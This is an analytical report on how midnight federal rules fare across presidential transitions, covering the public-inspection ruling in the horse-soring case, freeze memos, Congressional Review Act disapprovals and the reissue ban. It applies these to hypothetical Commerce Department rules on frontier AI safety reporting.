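The rule in the case was meant to stop "soring", in which trainers injure the legs of show horses to give them a high-stepping walk. The Agriculture Department proposed it in July 2016, held five public hearings and received more than 130,000 comments. It posted a signed final rule on its website on January 11, 2017. The Office of the Federal Register (OFR) put the rule on public inspection on January 19 and scheduled publication for January 24. Trump took office on January 20, and the department withdrew the rule on January 23 under the Priebus memo.

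The court held, by two votes to one, that the withdrawal was an unlawful repeal. Under the Federal Register Act, a document is valid against the public once OFR files it for inspection, and publication mainly serves as evidence that it is genuine. The rule was therefore already final on January 19, and the department could not drop it without taking comment or invoking a legal exemption.

Judge Neomi Rao dissented, arguing that public inspection is only a clerical step before publication and that in a 1996 case, *Kennecott*, the same court had let an agency withdraw a rule because it had not yet been published. The majority answered that the *Kennecott* rule had never left OFR's confidential processing, but did not decide whether posting a rule on the agency's own website would make it final.

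Other appeals courts may disagree. In the fuel economy case, the Second Circuit wrote that a regulation has no legal effect until publication, though it was deciding when the period for filing a lawsuit begins. The government told the Second Circuit that this period began at public inspection, which would have made the lawsuit late, but later told the D.C. Circuit that only publication counted.

The decision affects few rules. Febrizio searched OFR's records for January 15 to 31 in 2017 and 2021 and found 60 documents that the incoming administrations had withdrawn from public inspection. Most were notices. Only 17 were final rules, 14 in 2017 and three in 2021, while agencies published 864 final rules between election day and inauguration under Obama and 739 under Trump. But at least seven of the 17 were significant, including all three from 2021, so the decision is most likely to matter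 for the kind of rule a new president would want to stop.

*D.C. Circuit Holds Rules Are Final When Made Available for Public Inspection* predicts that, after this ruling, new administrations will suspend the rules they can no longer withdraw. Companies at least know that a withdrawn requirement is gone, but when a rule is suspended, an AI developer might have to decide whether to build a reporting system for a requirement that could still take effect.

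The horse rule's supporters waited five and a half years to win on appeal, and the case then went back to the trial court. That court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ruled again in *Humane Society of the United States v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2023), more than six years after the withdrawal.

### An AI rule filed for inspection on January 17

Suppose that in January 2029 the Commerce Department finishes a major rule requiring frontier developers to report safety test results, and the incoming president opposes it. OFR posts the rule for public inspection on Wednesday, January 17, and schedules publication for the following Tuesday, a wait one day longer than the horse rule's. The rule is due to take effect 60 days after publication, Congress receives its copy on time, and the new president reuses the 2025 memo.

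| Date in 2029 | What happens | What the new administration can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, January 17 | OFR posts the rule for public inspection | Nothing, because it is not yet in office |
| Saturday, January 20 | The new president takes office at noon and signs the memo | The memo orders Commerce to withdraw unpublished rules, but this one is already final under *Humane Society* |
| Monday, January 22 | The new leadership has its first working day | Let publication go ahead, or withdraw the rule and risk losing in court years later |
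| Tuesday, January 23 | The Federal Register publishes the rule | Start the process of delaying it |
| Wednesday, March 21 | The memo's 60 days run out | Delay the rule further, if Commerce has taken comment or has good cause |
| Saturday, March 24 | The rule takes effect unless Commerce has delayed it | Repeal it through a new rulemaking |

The memo's standard postponement does not delay this rule, because it ends three days before the rule is due to take effect. If OFR had published the rule on January 18, the day after posting it, the rule would have been due to take effect on March 19, and the postponement would have delayed it by two days. The 2001 memo added 60 days to a rule's own effective date, which would have moved the effective date of the rule published on January 23 to May 23.

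Commerce could still lawfully delay the rule if it moved quickly. It could propose a one-year delay on February 5, take comments until March 7 and issue a final delay before March 24. That leaves 17 days to answer the comments and get the delay through OIRA, which is tight but possible for a priority of the new president. The 60-day wait for major rules therefore gives the rule's opponents roughly enough time to delay it. If Commerce instead waited until mid-March and then claimed an emergency, the Second Circuit's rulings would count heavily against it.

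The rule would be less secure if Commerce had issued it under the exemption for military or foreign affairs, as an agency might do with an AI rule based on export controls. *Humane Society* requires comment before a withdrawal only where the law already requires comment, so the new leadership could probably invoke the same exemption and withdraw the rule on January 22. The final rules that the Trump administration pulled from public inspection in 2017 included a Treasury rule that relied on the foreign affairs exemption.

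A short delay would also remove the protection. If the Office of the Federal Register were still processing the rule confidentially at noon on January 20, Commerce could withdraw it by letter.

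## Congressional disapproval and the lookback window

Congress can still use the Congressional Review Act (CRA) to cancel a rule that survives the freeze memo. By early December 2026 it had cancelled 43 rules this way, all but one since 2017.

### How Congress cancels a rule

The process begins when an agency sends a new rule to the House, the Senate and GAO. The act uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, so it covers guidance and policy statements as well as regulations that have been through public comment. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) lists three exceptions: decisions about a particular case, rules about an agency's management, and rules about its internal organization that do not affect outsiders' rights. Congress has traditionally not used the act against unfinished rules, so Commerce's AI reporting proposal was never a likely target.

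Once Congress receives the rule, members have 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, not counting recesses of more than three days. Starting from the same date, the Senate has 60 days on which it meets to pass the resolution under a fast-track procedure. Under this procedure, 30 senators can pull a resolution out of committee after 20 days, debate lasts ten hours at most, and a simple majority decides. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The House has no special procedure, since its majority can normally bring up whatever it wants.

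The act also fixes the wording of the resolution. Each resolution covers a single rule and cancels all of it, so Congress cannot keep parts of the rule or send it back for changes.

The resolution then goes to the president. If the president signs it, the rule is void, the law treats it as though it had never taken effect, and the reissue ban applies. If the president vetoes it, the rule survives unless two-thirds of each house vote to override. By December 2025 presidents had vetoed 17 of these resolutions (Obama five, Trump one and Biden 11), according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

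The act bars judicial review of actions taken under it, and judges have generally refused to hear complaints that an agency failed to follow it. But Hart-Curran reports that two federal appeals courts heard constitutional challenges to the act, and both upheld it.

### When the window opens

Congress would have little time to examine a rule that arrived in December, so the act gives the next session a full period to review it. If a session ends before Congress has had a rule for 60 sitting days, the act treats the rule as though it had arrived on the 15th sitting day of the next session, and both review periods start again. Every annual session ends with a lookback window, but the window matters most after an election that changes the presidency.

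Congress counts sitting days so that an agency can't wait out the review period during a recess. The Senate counts each calendar day on which it meets. The House counts "legislative days," which last from when it convenes until it adjourns and can span more than one calendar day. In practice, the lookback window opens on the earlier of the dates these two counts give.

Nobody can know the window's opening date in advance because the count runs backwards from the final adjournment, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *After Midnight* points out. Suppose the House sits for 12 days in December, eight in November, none in October while members campaign, and 12 in September, for a total of 32. If it takes August off and sits for 14 days in each of July and June, the count reaches 60 at the start of June. If the House also sat for 14 days in October, the window would open a month later.

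The last three windows before a change of president opened on quite different dates.

| Election year | Window opened | Days before the election | Days before the inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | June 13 | 148 | 221 |
| 2020 | August 21 | 74 | 152 |
| 2024 | August 16 | 81 | 157 |

An agency that had planned around the 2024 date would have been nine weeks too late in 2016.

The Biden administration published the last rules from its April 2024 push by May 20, leaving a wide margin of 88 days before the lookback window opened. If Congress had kept to its 2016 calendar, the margin would have been 24 days.

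Whether a rule falls within the lookback window depends on when Congress receives it, which isn't always clear. In April 2026 GAO reported that agencies often don't know when Congress has received their rules, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The act doesn't define receipt, and Congress doesn't consistently confirm it. GAO recommended that Congress amend the law to clarify this. In 2025 the House voted to overturn a rule giving federal protection to the longfin smelt, a fish, even though the rule was published on July 30, 2024, 17 days before the window opened, according to American Action Forum's tracker of disapproval resolutions. The resolution has not become law.

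### Why cancellations come in clusters

Presidents rarely sign resolutions overturning their own administration's rules, and a Congress led by the president's party has little reason to pass them. The act is therefore most useful just after the presidency changes parties, if the new president's party controls both houses. It has done so after all five such changes since 1996, although in 2001 and 2021 it needed the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate.

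| Change of president | Rules cancelled from the previous president's last months | Cancelled by other routes during that presidency |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton to Bush, 2001 | 1 | 0 |
| Bush to Obama, 2009 | 0 | 0 |
| Obama to Trump, 2017 | 14 | 2 |
| Trump to Biden, 2021 | 3 | 0 |
| Biden to Trump, 2025 | 13 | 10, to early December 2026 |

Ballotpedia counted 42 cancelled rules up to December 11, 2025. The National Archives' *Public Laws* lists one more cancellation, signed on April 27, 2026. *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026), from the legislation tracker Incumbent, shows no others among the laws signed up to December 3.

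The Democratic Congress disapproved no rules in 2009, despite its large majorities and a Democratic president, so unified control makes disapproval possible but doesn't guarantee it. The Senate can debate each resolution for up to ten hours, at a time when a new president also wants it to confirm a cabinet and pass a budget.

Disapproval can also restore a rule, as one of the three cancellations of 2021 did. EPA had loosened its limits on methane from oil and gas wells in 2020, and the older limits came back when Congress cancelled that change. If an agency repealed an AI safety rule late in a president's term, the next Congress could undo the repeal in the same way.

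Under Trump, Congress also cancelled two actions by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that did not come from Obama's last months. One was a rule on arbitration clauses that the CFPB issued in July 2017, six months into Trump's presidency, when its director was still an Obama appointee. Congress could likewise cancel a frontier AI rule in the middle of a term if it came from an independent commission with holdover members. The other action, which matters more for AI, was a guidance document from 2013.

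### The 22 cancellations of 2025

The fullest analysis of the 2025 record is *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, which Jones and Revesz published in The Regulatory Review in February 2026. Part of it assesses a policy that Revesz ran as head of OIRA.

Jones and Revesz found that 13 of the 22 cancelled actions had reached Congress in the ordinary way, through the lookback window. Lawsuits had imposed deadlines on agencies for five of those 13. They write that agencies issued more than 100 major rules without such deadlines during the window, and that Congress cancelled only two of these that had been through OIRA.

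The article miscounts the ordinary cases that OIRA had not reviewed. It gives a total of five, which would leave one of the 13 unexplained, but describes six. A recount from the accompanying table, The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025*, also gives six.

| How the action reached Congress | Number | What Congress cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary submission, after a lawsuit set a deadline | 5 | Three Energy Department efficiency standards, EPA limits for tire factories, vehicle rules for Glen Canyon National Recreation Area |
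| Ordinary submission, reviewed by OIRA | 2 | EPA's methane charge and its rule on reclassifying sources of air pollution |
| Ordinary submission, not reviewed by OIRA | 6 | Two CFPB rules and one each on bank mergers, cryptocurrency brokers, appliance certification and marine archaeology |
| GAO opinion that the action was a rule | 6 | Federal land-use and oil leasing plans |
| Late submission by the next administration | 3 | Approvals of California's vehicle emission standards |

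The lookback window covered rules published well before the election. Agencies published four of the 13 ordinary cases between September 3 and October 9, 2024, and the other nine after election day. The first four wouldn't count as midnight rules under the narrow definition.

Eighteen of the 22 resolutions concerned the environment, energy or public lands, so a rule's subject affected its odds of being cancelled. None concerned AI, even though the AI Diffusion Rule came out inside the window. The closest parallel to a frontier reporting rule is probably the Internal Revenue Service's requirement that some cryptocurrency platforms report their users' sales. The agency published it on December 30, 2024, and Trump signed the resolution cancelling it 101 days later, on April 10, 2025, according to the National Archives' *119th Congress*, a list of that Congress's laws.

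### Whether finishing early worked

Jones and Revesz give two reasons why the list has few important rules. The administration finished its top priorities, including greenhouse gas limits for vehicles and power plants, before the window opened. Once it opened, OIRA weighed the chance of disapproval before letting a rule go forward.

The evidence for the first claim is good. Congress could not use the fast track against the power plant and vehicle rules in 2025, solely because of their dates. The article also notes that prominent Republicans acknowledged there were "a low number of consequential regulations" to cancel, which is more persuasive because they wanted more.

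The second claim is harder to judge. If OIRA held back the rules that Congress was most likely to cancel, we would expect a low cancellation rate among the rest, and we could learn nothing from it about the rules that never came out. Many large rules also set routine payment rates that no Congress would bother to cancel. Even so, Congress left in place some ambitious rules inside the window that it had the votes to cancel, including EPA's limits on lead dust in housing and its requirement to replace lead water pipes.

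Nor does the list show that the rules finished early were safe, since the next administration could still repeal them or stop enforcing them.

In *The Return of the Congressional Review Act*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Larkin (2024) calls the act a valuable way to restrain agencies. On that view, a rule finished early to avoid the next Congress has escaped the check the act was meant to provide. Jones and Revesz object that the process moves too fast for careful debate and may permanently remove parts of an agency's authority. The two sides mostly agree about what happened in 2025 but disagree about whether the officials who write a rule or the majority that follows them should have the last word.

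### Rules forced out by lawsuits

The five deadline cases are an awkward lesson for advocacy groups. When an agency is late with a rule that a statute requires, a group can sue and get a court order or settlement that sets a date for issuing it.

The Natural Resources Defense Council was a party to a September 2022 consent decree that set deadlines for Energy Department efficiency standards. The department published three of them, for walk-in coolers, gas water heaters and commercial refrigerators, between December 23, 2024 and January 21, 2025. EPA's tire factory limits followed a 2017 court order, and the Glen Canyon rule followed a settlement approved in April 2024. Congress cancelled all five rules in May 2025. Jones and Revesz call the lawsuits Pyrrhic victories because the groups lost the rules and the agencies now face the reissue ban.

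That judgment depends on what would have happened if the groups hadn't sued. The agencies might have issued nothing before the inauguration, and the next administration probably wouldn't have issued the rules either. The groups would still have had no rule, but a later administration would have been free to write one. The harm from a badly timed deadline is therefore the ban on writing a similar rule later.

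A late deadline in an AI statute would have the same problem. It may exempt a rule from a freeze memo, but it does not protect the rule from disapproval. If Congress ordered Commerce to issue a frontier AI rule by December 2028, the department could meet the deadline, avoid a freeze and still lose the rule by the following summer. A deadline in 2027 or early 2028 would reduce that risk.

### Actions that agencies never sent to Congress

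The other nine cancellations of 2025 broke with the usual assumption that a rule is safe from Congress once its window has closed. The window opens when Congress receives the rule. If an agency never sends an action to Congress because it doesn't think the action counts as a rule, the window never opens and so can't close. There are now two ways to open it years later.

A GAO opinion can open an older agency action to disapproval. If members of Congress think an agency should have submitted something to them, they ask GAO whether it counts as a rule. By congressional practice, a "yes" starts the period in which Congress can disapprove it. In 2025, members asked about land-use plans that the Bureau of Land Management had issued under Biden, which decide where people may mine, drill and graze on federal land. The Interior Department argued that neither it nor the courts had ever treated such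 plans as rules. GAO disagreed, publishing its decisions on three of them on June 25 and on a fourth on September 18. It reached the same conclusion about two oil leasing plans in Alaska. In December, Trump signed resolutions disapproving all six plans, the oldest of which dated from April 2022.

The next administration can also submit its predecessor's action to Congress itself. Under the Clean Air Act, California can set stricter vehicle standards than the rest of the country if EPA grants a waiver. Biden's EPA granted one in April 2023 and two in January 2025, and sent none of them to Congress. GAO had confirmed in 2023 that such waivers were not rules. Trump's EPA submitted all three in February 2025. GAO repeated its opinion, and the Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's nonpartisan adviser on procedure, agreed. According to American Action Forum, the Senate first used a resolution about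 hydrogen vehicles to settle the procedural objections. It then passed the three disapprovals, and Trump signed them on June 12.

After that, a majority in Congress no longer needed GAO's approval. In April 2026, without a GAO ruling, Congress cancelled a January 2023 Biden administration order that had closed about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota to new mining for 20 years. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reports that Representative Pete Stauber, the resolution's sponsor, argued that no ruling was necessary and blamed the Biden administration for not sending the order to Congress.

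Supporters see this as ordinary accountability. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning legal group, told Brugger that agencies should have been submitting these actions all along so that elected officials could review them. His argument has some force because the act defines a rule broadly and agencies have often ignored that definition. It is weaker for the California waivers, which GAO twice found to be outside the definition.

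Critics say the new practice has no obvious limit. Jones and Revesz argue that it could reach back to 1996, and that other land-use plans, and the oil and gas leases that depend on them, are now legally uncertain. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican who chairs the environment committee, expected such cases to be "very, very rare". Within ten months, Congress had cancelled the Minnesota order and passed two more resolutions against approvals of California rules, one on ships at berth and the other on harbor craft such as tugboats. Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026) records the Senate vote on the ships resolution as 51–46, with two Republicans opposed. Both resolutions were awaiting Trump's signature on December 7, according to gCaptain's *Congress Votes to Roll Back California’s Controversial Ship and Harbor Craft Emissions* (2026).

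Courts may yet limit Congress's use of disapprovals. California and other states have sued over the 2025 disapprovals, arguing that Congress in effect cancelled state rules, which the Constitution doesn't allow. As of February 2026, the court had not decided whether it could hear the case. Separately, Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, ruled against EPA's attempt to revoke six of California's waivers, according to Legal Planet's *Congressional Review Act*. Stone (2026) reports in *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* that California is likely to sue again if Trump signs the two port resolutions.

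### Whether Congress could cancel old AI guidance

Much of the federal government's work on AI safety takes the form of guidance, which agencies seldom send to Congress. Suppose that in June 2029 the Commerce Department publishes guidance on the safety tests it expects frontier developers to run before releasing a model, but doesn't send it to Congress. In January 2033 a president from the other party takes office with majorities in both houses.

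Congress could cancel the guidance in 2033 under the Congressional Review Act. The guidance addresses developers in general, applies to the future and sets out policy, so it very likely meets the Act's definition of a rule, and none of the three exceptions fits. The 60-day period for disapproval would never have started, so a senator could ask GAO for an opinion on whether the guidance is a rule, or Commerce's new leadership could submit it to Congress. The Senate would then need only a simple majority to pass a disapproval resolution.

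Congress has cancelled agency guidance five years after it was issued. In 2013 the CFPB published guidance on discrimination in car loans made through dealers. GAO decided in 2017 that the guidance was a rule, and in May 2018 Trump signed the resolution cancelling it.

Other AI documents would be less exposed to disapproval. A technical note on how to measure a model's error rate sets no policy, so GAO might well find that it isn't a rule. An agreement to test one company's model applies to a particular case, which could also exempt it. But GAO thought the California waivers were exempt for the same reason, and Congress cancelled them anyway, so the protection depends on whether the Senate respects the exemption.

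Congress may have little reason to disapprove the guidance, because the new president's officials could withdraw it in a day, with no comment period or vote. A resolution takes up Senate time, and its only added effect is the ban on reissuing the guidance. Opponents would therefore probably use one on a document they expected a later administration to bring back, which could include a well-known standard for frontier AI testing.

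Commerce could remove most of this risk by sending the guidance to both houses and GAO in June 2029. The clocks would then start and run out while the president who issued the guidance could still veto a resolution. The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives agencies the same advice about guidance documents in general. Submitting the guidance wouldn't concede that it needed public comment, because the act covers many documents that don't need it. The department should also keep proof of delivery, given GAO's findings about receipt, and avoid submitting anything late in an election year.

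### What Congress can do from January 2027

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Trump will be president until January 2029. Congress can still use the act in this period, but mostly to force votes and vetoes.

Rules that the Trump administration sends to Congress in the last 60 sitting days of 2026 will carry over to the new session. Democrats can then use the fast-track process to pass disapprovals of those rules, and of any that arrive later, by simple majority, but Trump can veto the disapprovals. *So, About That Election* (Washington Policy Review, 2026) counted at least 54 Democratic seats in the Senate and 254 in the House on November 8, with two Senate and 19 House races undecided. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if Democrats won every undecided race, they would need 11 Republican senators and 17 Republican representatives.

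Senate Democrats previewed this strategy while still in the minority. In May 2026 the Senate took up nine resolutions against CFPB actions on overdrafts, credit reporting and debt collection, according to Newsroom America. The targets included the bureau's withdrawals of interpretive rules, policy statements and advisory opinions, according to the White House's *Statements of Administration Policy*. Both parties now treat guidance as something Congress can review, and Democrats have extended this to withdrawals of guidance. If Commerce withdrew guidance on frontier AI in 2027, Democrats could pass a resolution against the withdrawal, but they would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

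A vote of this kind still has some use because it puts members on record and makes a president defend a decision in public. Agencies may also avoid actions that would produce an embarrassing vote. Similar efforts by Republicans, sometimes with help from moderate Democrats, led to 11 vetoes by Biden and removed no rules.

The change of control also helps protect Biden-era actions, because a Democratic Congress is unlikely to send Trump more disapprovals, which he would probably sign. Governor Gavin Newsom of California complained that Republicans were using their "final days controlling Congress" to pass the port resolutions. Barring an unusual bipartisan vote, old guidance and waivers should be safe from Congress until at least January 2029.

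A new AI rule is most likely to survive congressional review in these two years, provided the president supports it. If the Trump administration finished a frontier reporting rule in 2027 and sent it to Congress promptly, opponents would have to override a veto, and the fast-track period for disapproving the rule would end well before the next president took office. If the rule were finished in the autumn of 2028, the Congress elected that November could still use the fast track to disapprove it.

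## The ban on reissuing a disapproved rule

Once Congress cancels a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency can never issue one that is "substantially the same" unless a later law specifically authorizes it.

The ban applies even if an older statute requires the agency to act. In 2022 Congress ordered EPA to charge oil and gas companies for methane emissions. In 2025 Congress cancelled the rule that carried out the order, and then postponed the charge until 2034, as Hart-Curran reports. Unless Congress changes the law again, EPA will have to collect the charge under a rule that differs substantially from the first.

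The act does not define "substantially the same", and its definition of a rule covers "the whole or a part" of an agency's statement. Lawyers therefore disagree about what to compare. On the whole-rule reading, a court compares the entire new rule with the entire cancelled one, so an agency may reuse one chapter of a long cancelled rule. On the provision-by-provision reading, Congress has cancelled each provision separately, so the agency may not reissue any of them.

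### Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC

The main case on the ban concerns telephone companies. Since 2007 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required them to report breaches of customers' call and billing records. In 2016 it issued a much broader privacy order, mostly aimed at internet providers. The order set rules for what companies had to tell customers about the data they collected, when they needed consent to use it, and how they had to secure it. It also extended the breach reporting requirement to personal information such as names and Social Security numbers. Congress disapproved the whole order, President Trump signed the resolution on April 3, 2017, and the FCC went back to its 2007 rules.

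In December 2023 the FCC voted 3–2 to again extend breach reporting to personal information, and the rule appeared in the Federal Register in February 2024. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented, partly because he thought the new rule was substantially the same as the one Congress had cancelled. Industry groups sued, and the case went to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

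In *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025), a Sixth Circuit panel upheld the rule by two votes to one. The CRA bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it, but all three judges held that they could hear the claim because the FCC had issued the new rule under its ordinary rulemaking powers. If other courts agree, a company can sue to enforce the ban against any reissued rule that applies to it. An AI developer facing a revived reporting requirement could easily show the injury needed to sue.

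Judge Jane Stranch's majority opinion adopted the whole-rule reading. The 2017 resolution named the entire 2016 order, so the majority compared the new rule with all of it. Breach reporting was a small part of the old order and the only subject of the new one, so the two were not substantially the same. The majority added that the FCC would win even if the court compared only the breach provisions, because the 2024 version also covered phone relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities, gave companies more freedom in how they notify customers, and made an exception for employees who access data in good faith.

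Judge Richard Griffin, dissenting, compared the breach provisions alone and found them nearly identical. Both versions covered personal information, dropped the 2007 requirement that a breach be intentional, added the FCC to the agencies that companies must notify, and gave companies 30 days to tell customers. He dismissed the differences as minor and technical. The judges disagreed about both what to compare and how much an agency must change. Even if every court compared individual provisions as Griffin did, courts would still have to decide how much change is enough.

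The industry groups asked the full court to rehear the case. The court paused proceedings in October 2025 while the FCC, by then under Republican control, considered reversing the rule. It reopened the case in June 2026 because the agency had not finished, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Data Breach Rules Still Under Review, Agency Says* (2026). The FCC still opposed a rehearing, even though its chairman had voted against the rule. On July 31 the Sixth Circuit's order in *Ohio Telecom Ass'n v. FCC* (2026) granted the rehearing and vacated the panel's ruling, which is no longer binding.

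The full court heard argument on October 21. Judges put hard questions to both sides, according to Neenan's *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act* (2026). The court had not ruled when he wrote on October 27. The case could end without settling the question, because the court might find that the FCC never had the power to issue the rule, or the FCC might repeal it and make the case moot.

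### How others have applied the ban

Max Sarinsky argues in *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that until this case nearly everyone compared the new rule as a whole with the disapproved rule as a whole. He writes that agencies under both parties have issued new rules that kept some provisions of a disapproved one.

He counts the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on the same side. In *Safari Club International v. Haaland* (2022), that court rejected a claim that Congress's cancellation of a broad rule also barred a narrower one, because the two were not "substantively identical", according to the FCC's *Response to Petitions for Rehearing En Banc* (2026). The decision helps agencies, but the phrase only loosely matches the act's wording, since two rules can be substantially the same without being identical. A ban on identical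 rules alone would stop very little.

In 2017 Congress cancelled a Labor Department rule on when states could drug-test people applying for unemployment benefits. The department issued a replacement in 2019 that gave states more freedom to decide, and Congress left it alone. Hart-Curran treats this as tacit approval, but the act forbids courts and agencies to infer anything from Congress's failure to disapprove a rule. This was also an easy case because the president who had signed the cancellation was still in office, whereas a revived AI rule would more likely come from the party whose earlier rule had been cancelled.

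### The best argument for each reading

The strongest argument for comparing whole rules is that Congress has to accept or reject a rule as a package, so a vote against it reveals little about any one provision. Sarinsky notes that a large rule probably contains provisions that no member of Congress objected to or even noticed. On the provision-by-provision reading, the agency would permanently lose all of them. The panel majority worried that even definitions would be off limits. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that backed the FCC in court, warned of permanent gaps in regulation.

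Griffin argues that the ban should cover each provision because an agency could otherwise escape it easily. If Congress canceled an order containing Rules A, B, C and D, the agency could issue A and B in one order and C and D in another, and neither would be substantially the same as the original. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, compared this to a child who is told not to eat a pie and takes two or three slices. The majority answered that Congress could prevent this by writing more specific resolutions. That answer is weak because a resolution can only cancel a whole rule.

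Each side also says that Congress can correct a bad result, but doing so would be hard either way. The FCC points out that Congress can disapprove the new rule, though normally only by overriding the president's veto. Griffin replies that Congress can pass a law restoring the agency's power, which would usually take 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign. In practice, the rule's opponents would need an exceptional majority under the whole-rule reading, while its supporters would need one under the provision-by-provision reading.

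The two readings would also give agencies opposite incentives. If courts compare whole rules, an agency has a reason to put many requirements into one large rule, since any piece it later reissues would be only a small part of the original. If courts bar each provision, disapproval of a large rule issued late in a term could stop the agency from reissuing any of its requirements. The agency would do better to issue the parts it most wants to keep separately or earlier, or leave them for a later administration.

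### A frontier AI rule in one piece or three

Suppose the Commerce Department publishes a single final rule for developers of frontier models on December 1, 2028. It requires quarterly reports on training runs and safety tests, notice within three days of serious incidents such as the theft of model weights, and minimum security standards for the weights. A new president and Congress cancel it in April 2029. In 2033 another administration wants to restore the requirements, and Congress has passed no new law on the subject.

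| What Commerce tries to issue in 2033 | Lawful if courts compare whole rules? | Lawful if courts bar each provision? |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts, lightly edited | No | No |
| Incident notices alone, same text | Probably | No |
| Quarterly reports and security standards, same text | Unclear | No |
| Incident notices with a new trigger, deadline and recipient | Yes | Depends on how much change the court requires |
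| Independent safety audits, which the 2028 rule did not cover | Yes | Yes |

Even under the panel's approach, the best answer Commerce could hope for in the second row is "probably." Breach reporting was a small part of the FCC's 2016 order, but each part of the AI rule might account for a third of it. If the quarterly reports made up most of the 2028 rule, a court could find that a new rule requiring the same reports was substantially the same as the old one.

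If Commerce had published the three parts as three separate rules on the same day, Congress would need a separate resolution, and separate Senate time, to cancel each one. If it cancelled only the quarterly reporting rule, the incident notices and security standards would stay in force, and Commerce would lose only the right to reissue the reporting rule.

Splitting the rule helps less if Congress cancels every part, as it did with California's three vehicle waivers in 2025. Under the provision-by-provision reading, Commerce would then be no better off than if it had issued a single AI rule. Under the whole-rule reading, it would be worse off, because a new rule covering only incidents would match one that Congress had cancelled. Commerce might argue that a new rule combining all three parts was unlike any of the cancelled rules, but a court would probably see that as an evasion.

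An agency therefore has the strongest reason to split a rule when Congress is likely to object to only some parts of it, and while the Sixth Circuit might still adopt Griffin's reading. The obvious part to separate is the one the incoming party is least likely to oppose, which might be the security standards if both parties want to keep model weights from foreign governments.

Splitting the rule would also make more work for Commerce, which would have to write three economic analyses and get three rules through White House review in the same months. Each rule would need its own definition of a frontier model. If the incident rule borrowed its definition from the reporting rule, cancelling the reporting rule could make it unclear which developers had to send incident notices.

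### When losing a rule is worse than never issuing it

Commerce never finished its reporting rule, so Congress had no final rule to disapprove, and a future administration can propose the same text. If Commerce had published a final version in December 2024 and Congress had disapproved it, the ban would now apply. An agency can therefore be worse off finishing a rule than leaving it as a proposal.

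That is true only under certain conditions:

- Congress is likely to cancel the rule, because it falls inside the lookback window and the new president's party has both the votes and the interest to use them.
- The rule achieves little before Congress cancels it, for example because companies do not have to comply yet.
- A later administration will want substantially the same requirements, and Congress is unlikely to authorize them in a new law.
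- The ban covers the parts that administration wants. Under the provision-by-provision reading it covers all of them. Under the whole-rule reading it may cover only a rule of similar scope.

The third condition is the least certain for AI. The computing power thresholds and safety tests in a rule written in 2028 would probably be out of date by 2033, so a new administration would want to rewrite much of the rule. But a judge who shared Griffin's view could call new thresholds a technical change and ask whether developers still had to send the government the same kind of report every quarter.

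If Congress would probably leave the rule alone, the ban poses only a small risk, to be weighed against the benefit of having the rule in force. Waiting helps only if a later administration takes up the proposal, and developers have no duty to report anything in the meantime.

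## The legal cost of rushing a rule

A late rule that survives a freeze memo and Congress can still be struck down in court. Judges apply the same standard to late rules as to any others, but agencies tend to shorten some of the steps judges check when time is running out. An agency that loses in court is usually free to try again, but after a change of party its new leaders may welcome the loss and let the rule go.

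### Six shortcuts and how courts treat them

An agency can save weeks by shortening the comment period. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum, so courts ask whether the public had a meaningful opportunity to comment on a rule of that length and difficulty. In August 2020 the Justice Department proposed broad changes to immigration appeals, allowed 30 days for comment, and published the final rule on December 16. In *Centro Legal de la Raza v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2021), a federal judge in California blocked the rule, partly because she found 30 days too short for such a large change during a pandemic. Commerce's AI reporting proposal was much narrower, so a court might well have accepted its 30-day period.

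Skipping comment altogether saves far more time, but an agency usually has to show good cause, and courts read that exception narrowly. An agency can show good cause if comment is impracticable because waiting would put people in danger, unnecessary because the change is trivial, or contrary to the public interest because advance warning would defeat the rule, as when traders could act before a price control begins. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit threw out an interim final rule that let the engine maker Navistar pay a penalty and keep selling truck engines that broke a pollution limit. EPA argued that Navistar would otherwise soon have to stop selling them, but the court found no emergency beyond the threat to the company's profits. An approaching inauguration would be an even weaker reason to skip comment, because its date is known years ahead. Evidence that a new AI model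 could help someone build a biological weapon might qualify as good cause.

An agency can use the exemption for military and foreign affairs without an emergency, but the rule must concern those subjects. Some courts ask whether public comment would have "definitely undesirable international consequences". Others ask whether the rule "clearly and directly" involves the conduct of international relations, as Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee in Washington, did in *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* (2020). In July 2019 the administration had issued a rule, without comment, that denied asylum to most people who reached the southern border through another country without seeking protection there. Kelly struck it down because its effect on talks with other countries was too indirect.

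Rushing a rule on AI chip exports carries less legal risk, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from notice and comment and from the usual court review. A rule requiring American developers to report their safety tests would be much harder to classify as foreign affairs, a category that is also exempt from notice and comment.

An agency that does take comments can save time by answering them briefly, but it must still respond to any that raise a significant problem. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a plan to cut smog-forming pollution in 23 states while a lawsuit went ahead. Lower courts had already paused the plan in 12 of those states, and the majority found that EPA had not explained why it would still be cost-effective in the other 11. Four justices dissented, and Revesz also thinks EPA had given the explanation the majority wanted. So one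 reply that judges consider inadequate can stop a rule, even if the agency answered hundreds of other comments well.

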